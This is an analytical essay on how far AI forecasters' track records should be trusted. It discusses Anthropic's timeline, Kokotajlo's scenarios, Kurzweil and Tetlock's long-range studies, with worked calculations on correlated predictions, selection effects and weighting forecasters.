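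A disagreement about Anthropic's timeline can be scored next year. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of this at about 6%. He proposed counting the prediction as false if AI clearly can't automate nearly all AI research by the start of July 2027. Anthropic gave no probability, so he assumed 50%, which would give the company a Brier score of 0.25 either way. Greenblatt's score will be 0.004 if the prediction fails and 0.88 if it comes true.

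Greenblatt may well be right about the date, but he has already underestimated some of the progress along the way. He relied partly on a trend that put METR's 80% time horizon at three hours by the end of 2026, and a model reached that in the spring.

### What a commercial interest implies

Company leaders benefit when investors and customers expect rapid progress. That gives them a reason to exaggerate, and Todd found that they were the main group to overestimate progress. But we can't infer the size of their errors from their financial interest. Most superforecasters and members of the public have much less to gain from optimism about AI, and by Todd's account they underestimated progress by more than company leaders overestimated it.

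Leaders also see results from unreleased models and know what their companies are about to build, which should help most with forecasts about the next few months. They can also influence the outcome. Redwood Research suggests that Anthropic's staff may use AI for as much of their code as possible partly to learn how to work with it, which would raise the share of code written by AI, the figure Amodei was predicting.

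Their optimism may also be sincere. People who expected rapid progress were presumably more likely to start AI companies, and they will look like good forecasters whenever progress is rapid. Few company leaders give probabilities. Amodei did when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that models as capable as Nobel Prize winners in many fields would exist within about two to four years. Musk said in 2025 that digital superintelligence would arrive that year or "next year for sure". Taken as a probability of 100%, his forecast would receive an infinite penalty under a log score if 2026 ends without digital superintelligence.

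Commercial interest is a bigger problem when leaders report on their own record. In October 2025 Amodei said that his prediction about code was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but narrowed this to "many teams" when the interviewer asked. Redwood Research was more worried about this statement than about the missed deadline, and advised readers to trust precise figures in official documents over casual remarks. In a later interview with Patel, Amodei said that AI had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a forecast about the next decade, but almost any miss on a six-month deadline would fall within it.

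At Davos in January 2026, he made another prediction, saying that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish (Fortune, 2026). Applying Todd's rule of thumb to that range gives a date between July 2026 and January 2029.

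## What a short-range record says about longer forecasts

Most graded forecasts looked a few months or years ahead. It is harder to decide whether to believe the same forecasters about the years after that. Collier found parts of AI 2027 implausible, but thought Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was "a pretty good track record". After they had gone through the essay together, she asked him how far it should move her towards trusting him. He replied, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

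Anyone who goes from "right so far" to "trust the rest" is assuming that:

- the correct predictions were separate successes, and not one success counted many times
- the forecaster didn't come to attention just because the predictions came true
- they came true because of skill, and not because of a habit that happened to suit those years
- the same skill works over longer ranges and on new kinds of question.

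### Many predictions, one underlying fact

Benchmark scores, AI revenue, demand for chips and the number of chatbot users all depend partly on how fast AI improves, so a forecaster who gets that speed right will probably get many of these right too. A commenter on Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), which grades the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions, gives the extreme case of someone who makes 1,000 predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes. The predictions would almost certainly all be right or all be wrong.

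Suppose every pair of n predictions has the same correlation r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. The hit rate is then only as reliable as one based on

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent predictions. Spicer graded 35 claims from the 2021 scenario and found 54% of them fully right. If r is 0.3, those claims are worth 35 ÷ (1 + 34 × 0.3) = 35 ÷ 11.2, or about three independent predictions.

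| Correlation | 35 claims are worth | Standard error of the 54% hit rate | 350 claims would be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 8 points | 350 |
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 18 points | 9.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 28 points | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 39 points | 1.7 |

Splitting the scenario into ten times as many claims would barely help, because if the correlation between claims is 0.3, any number of them is equivalent to at most 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, independent claims.

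The 0.3 correlation is only an illustration, because measuring the real figure would take many scenarios from different periods. It is probably higher among claims about language models and lower between those claims and ones about politics. Kokotajlo's technical claims did much better than his political ones, so the speed of AI progress can't have determined how every claim turned out. A grader could instead group claims that depend on the same fact and count each group once. For the 2021 scenario, the groups might be the speed of progress, the order in which capabilities arrived, the supply of chips, and propaganda and politics. Kokotajlo did well on the first two and badly on the others. Four group results provide far less evidence than 35 claims seem to, but more than a single lucky guess would.

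The same discount applies to misses. Several of AI 2027's measures ran late together, which may reflect one mistake about speed rather than several.

### Picking the winner afterwards

Imagine that 100 people wrote scenarios in 2021, and that each had a 3% chance of closely matching events by luck. The chance that at least one of them would match is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 95%.

Readers in 2026 would find that scenario and admire its author even if nobody in the group had any skill. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes Tetlock's point that some lucky hits are inevitable when many people make many forecasts.

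It is hard to know how large the group was. Few people wrote anything as detailed as Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, and if there were only ten such scenarios, the chance of a lucky match falls to 26%. But ten is probably too low, because shorter essays and lists of predictions might also have become famous if they had come true.

This kind of selection weakens the evidence but doesn't remove it. Suppose 5 of the 100 writers are skilled and have a 30% chance of a close match, while the other 95 have a 3% chance. On average, 1.5 skilled writers and 2.85 lucky ones will match. A writer who matches therefore has about a 34% chance of being skilled, compared with 5% for a writer chosen at random. A second match at the same odds raises that chance to 84%.

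A second forecast is also a fairer test because people can choose whom to follow before they know the result. If they follow one unskilled writer, the chance of a lucky match is 3%, however many other people make forecasts. Kokotajlo had been singled out in roughly this way by April 2025, when Scott Alexander was already citing the 2021 essay to introduce AI 2027.

The second test gave a less clear result than the first, since events have mostly run somewhat behind AI 2027. The two tests also weren't independent, because both scenarios assume that language models will keep improving quickly. That one correct belief, whether lucky or well founded, could explain much of the success of both. The 84% is therefore too high for him.

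### Skill or a habit of expecting more

Collier, a moderate by instinct, recalled someone writing on Twitter that "crazy bullish futurists" had been right about AI more often than "sensible moderates", and she agreed. But anyone who always expects more progress than others do will look skilled as long as others expect too little.

In Steinhardt's contest, someone with little knowledge of AI could have improved on the crowd's forecasts for June 2022 by adding 10 points to each. This would have cut the average error on the two language benchmarks from 24 points to 14, but raised it on the two computer-vision benchmarks from 3 points to 11.

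The same high expectations have made forecasts less accurate in other fields. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, domain experts had higher expectations than superforecasters, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* likewise thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software.

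The most useful questions for separating skill from habit are those on which a forecaster expects less than the crowd. A habitual optimist will rarely have any. A skilled forecaster should have some, and should usually be closer than the crowd on them. Three other kinds of question would also help:

- **Order:** Which of two benchmarks will AI solve first? Speeding everything up by the same factor doesn't change the answer.
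- **Upper limits:** How likely is it that revenue will more than quadruple next year? Someone who always expects more will put too much probability on such extremes.
- **Other technologies:** How much carbon dioxide will machines remove from the air by 2030? A general enthusiasm for technology won't be much help if progress is slow.

On this evidence, Kokotajlo's forecasts seem to reflect more than a habitual lean toward fast or slow progress. He got the order of capabilities right and correctly expected no jump in economic growth by 2026. His errors also went both ways, since he overestimated chip factories and propaganda and underestimated the spread of chatbots. However, there is no crowd forecast from 2021 to compare with his.

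Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that in the AI Digest survey for 2025, people who expected AGI soon scored about the same as people who expected it later.

### Accuracy over decades

Skilled forecasters may lose their advantage at longer range. According to Muehlhauser, most questions in the Good Judgment Project, where the superforecasters earned their name, covered only the next one to six months. He searched for forecasts of ten years or more and found them hard to learn from. Many were too vague to grade, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no baseline for comparison. He also commissioned a new study of old forecasts, which had some of the same problems.

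Karnofsky is more hopeful in *the track record of futurists seems fine*. He gives hit rates of 44% for Asimov, 47% for Clarke and 32% for Heinlein on predictions made at least 30 years ahead, excluding ambiguous results. The differences were larger on the harder predictions, where Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein got 1 of 17.

Karnofsky also discusses *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. A later study judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate, but Muehlhauser reads Kahn and Wiener as having been 90–95% sure of them. Karnofsky concludes that past futurists were often too confident, but could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. He has no baseline to compare them with, so his conclusion depends heavily on his own sense of which predictions were hard.

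Kurzweil's 1999 book made predictions for both 2009 and 2019, which allows a comparison of his ten-year and twenty-year forecasts. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that volunteers rated 42% of the 2009 predictions true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. For 2019, false ratings outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. The extra decade probably made his predictions less accurate, but some of the drop could be due to the graders. A second group of volunteers had already rated the 2009 predictions much more harshly, with 30% true and 57% false.

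The most careful long-range study is by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked forecasters which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change. These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

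| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Borders:** experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The baseline forecast for every country is the actual frequency of such events, which nobody could have known at the time. At 25 years, the nuclear experts' score was still half the baseline's. Knowledge of border disputes gave no advantage at any range, and the forecasters' lead over the baseline shrank from about a third at 5 years to about an eighth at 25.

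Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls more slowly for forecasters who do better at the start. That would support trusting people with good short-range records, but the evidence is thin. Only 15 of the 47 forecasters counted as nuclear experts, and they spent about a minute on each country. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers, and two of them did so in the same year, when Pakistan's tests followed India's. The researchers had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and AI has not been slow-moving.

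The 1997 group also forecast the use of nuclear weapons in combat. The nuclear experts gave it a 5% chance within 10 years, compared with 13% from the others, and the experts' lower figure scored better. But both gave almost the same probability for the next 100 years, 40% and 42%, so their short-range accuracy doesn't help in choosing between their long-range forecasts. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, by contrast, participants disagreed about the distant future, but their short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on risk.

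The nuclear experts' lead also depended on there having been no nuclear war. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, their average Brier score on these questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Until a disaster happens, forecasters who give disasters low probabilities will usually have better records than those who give them higher ones.

Forecasting platforms have far more data, but *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found too many confounding factors for a confident conclusion. For example, people may ask easier questions about the distant future than about next month, which would make long-range forecasting look easier than it is.

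### Years or technological transitions

Kokotajlo thinks years are the wrong unit for measuring how far ahead an AI forecast looks. AI 2027 covers more technological change than his 2021 essay, even though it looks fewer years ahead, which should have made it easier. He told Collier that the essay covered the three transitions from text prediction to agents. AI 2027 adds large groups of agents working together, models that keep learning while in use, completely new designs, and an intelligence explosion.

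If a forecaster has an 80% chance of getting each transition right, given that the earlier ones were right, the chance of getting three in a row right is 51%, and the chance for four is 41%. The difficulty of forecasting each transition matters more here than the number of transitions, because at 60% each the chance of getting all four right falls to 13%. Later transitions may be harder to forecast because they have fewer precedents.

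This is a sensible warning about Kokotajlo's own record. If AI speeds up AI research, two years could bring as much change as the previous five, and a forecast for 2028 could be harder than its date suggests. But transitions are hard to count. The move from chatbots to agents could count as one step or several, and it is much easier to see which steps mattered afterwards. Before relying on this measure, one would want several forecasters to list in advance the transitions they expect.

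### A worked example

Suppose Mira gives a 60% chance that AI will take over AI research by the end of 2028, while Tom gives 10%. A reader who trusts them equally would average the two to get 35%.

On past questions about benchmarks and revenue, Mira gave 60% to what happened and Tom gave 30%. Each independent question therefore favours her by 2 to 1. If the questions were worth about three independent ones, the whole record favours her by 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1. The reader's weight on Mira rises from 50% to 89%, and the combined forecast becomes

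0.89 × 60% + 0.11 × 10% = 54%.

This assumes that whoever was better on the old questions is also better on the new one. But predicting a benchmark score is different from predicting when AI can run a research programme by itself. Let t be the chance that Mira's advantage carries over. If it doesn't, the reader goes back to equal weights, so

weight on Mira = t × 89% + (1 − t) × 50%.

| Chance that the advantage carries over | Weight on Mira | Combined forecast |
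|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89% | 54% |
| 50% | 69% | 45% |
| 20% | 58% | 39% |
| 0% | 50% | 35% |

More success on the old kind of question can raise Mira's weight only so far. If t is 50%, her weight can never exceed 75%, even if she beats Tom on a thousand more benchmarks. A few questions closer to the disagreement would be more informative, such as how much AI will speed up research at a particular company next year. They could show whether her advantage carries over, and the chance that it does is the most uncertain number in the calculation.

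The reader may hold a view that differs from both Mira's and Tom's. Collier grows more sceptical of a forecast with each way it departs from past experience. She pointed out that at almost any moment in history, people would have been right to predict that they wouldn't live through an industrial revolution. Kokotajlo objected that economists who reasoned this way two hundred years ago would have rejected any forecast of what has happened since. A good record for Mira doesn't settle that argument, though it should move a reader who started close to Tom's 10%.

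### The case for using records anyway

A reader who ignores track records still has to decide whom to believe. Credentials don't settle the question, because people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines, as Sarma and colleagues observe. Formal models don't remove the problem either, because someone has to use judgement to choose the model, as *Assessing Kurzweil* points out. Readers who examine the arguments themselves will tend to find the ones that fit their existing views more convincing, whereas a track record at least partly tests a forecaster against events.

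Tetlock and colleagues add that giving past accuracy no weight is itself an extreme position. It means being certain that some break with the past has made all earlier evidence useless, or in Mira's case that t is exactly zero. Sceptics answer that false confidence about unknowable things is the greater danger. That is a good reason to keep t low for unfamiliar questions, but not to set it at zero.

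Track records also give evidence of forecasters' honesty, which may last better than their accuracy. Kurzweil counted 102 of his 108 predictions as correct, or 127 of 147 in another tally, a far higher share than either group of volunteers found. That is a reason to be careful with his accounts of later predictions, whatever their range. Kokotajlo accepted most of the misses Collier raised, so readers have more reason to trust his account of where he went wrong.

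The accuracy a reader needs also depends on the decision. Someone choosing a single date for a large investment needs a precise forecast, which a few years of good results can't guarantee. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AI forecasts to build scenarios rather than to plan around exact dates. Mira's record makes her scenario plausible enough that a planner preparing for both early and late arrival should include it, even without believing her over Tom.
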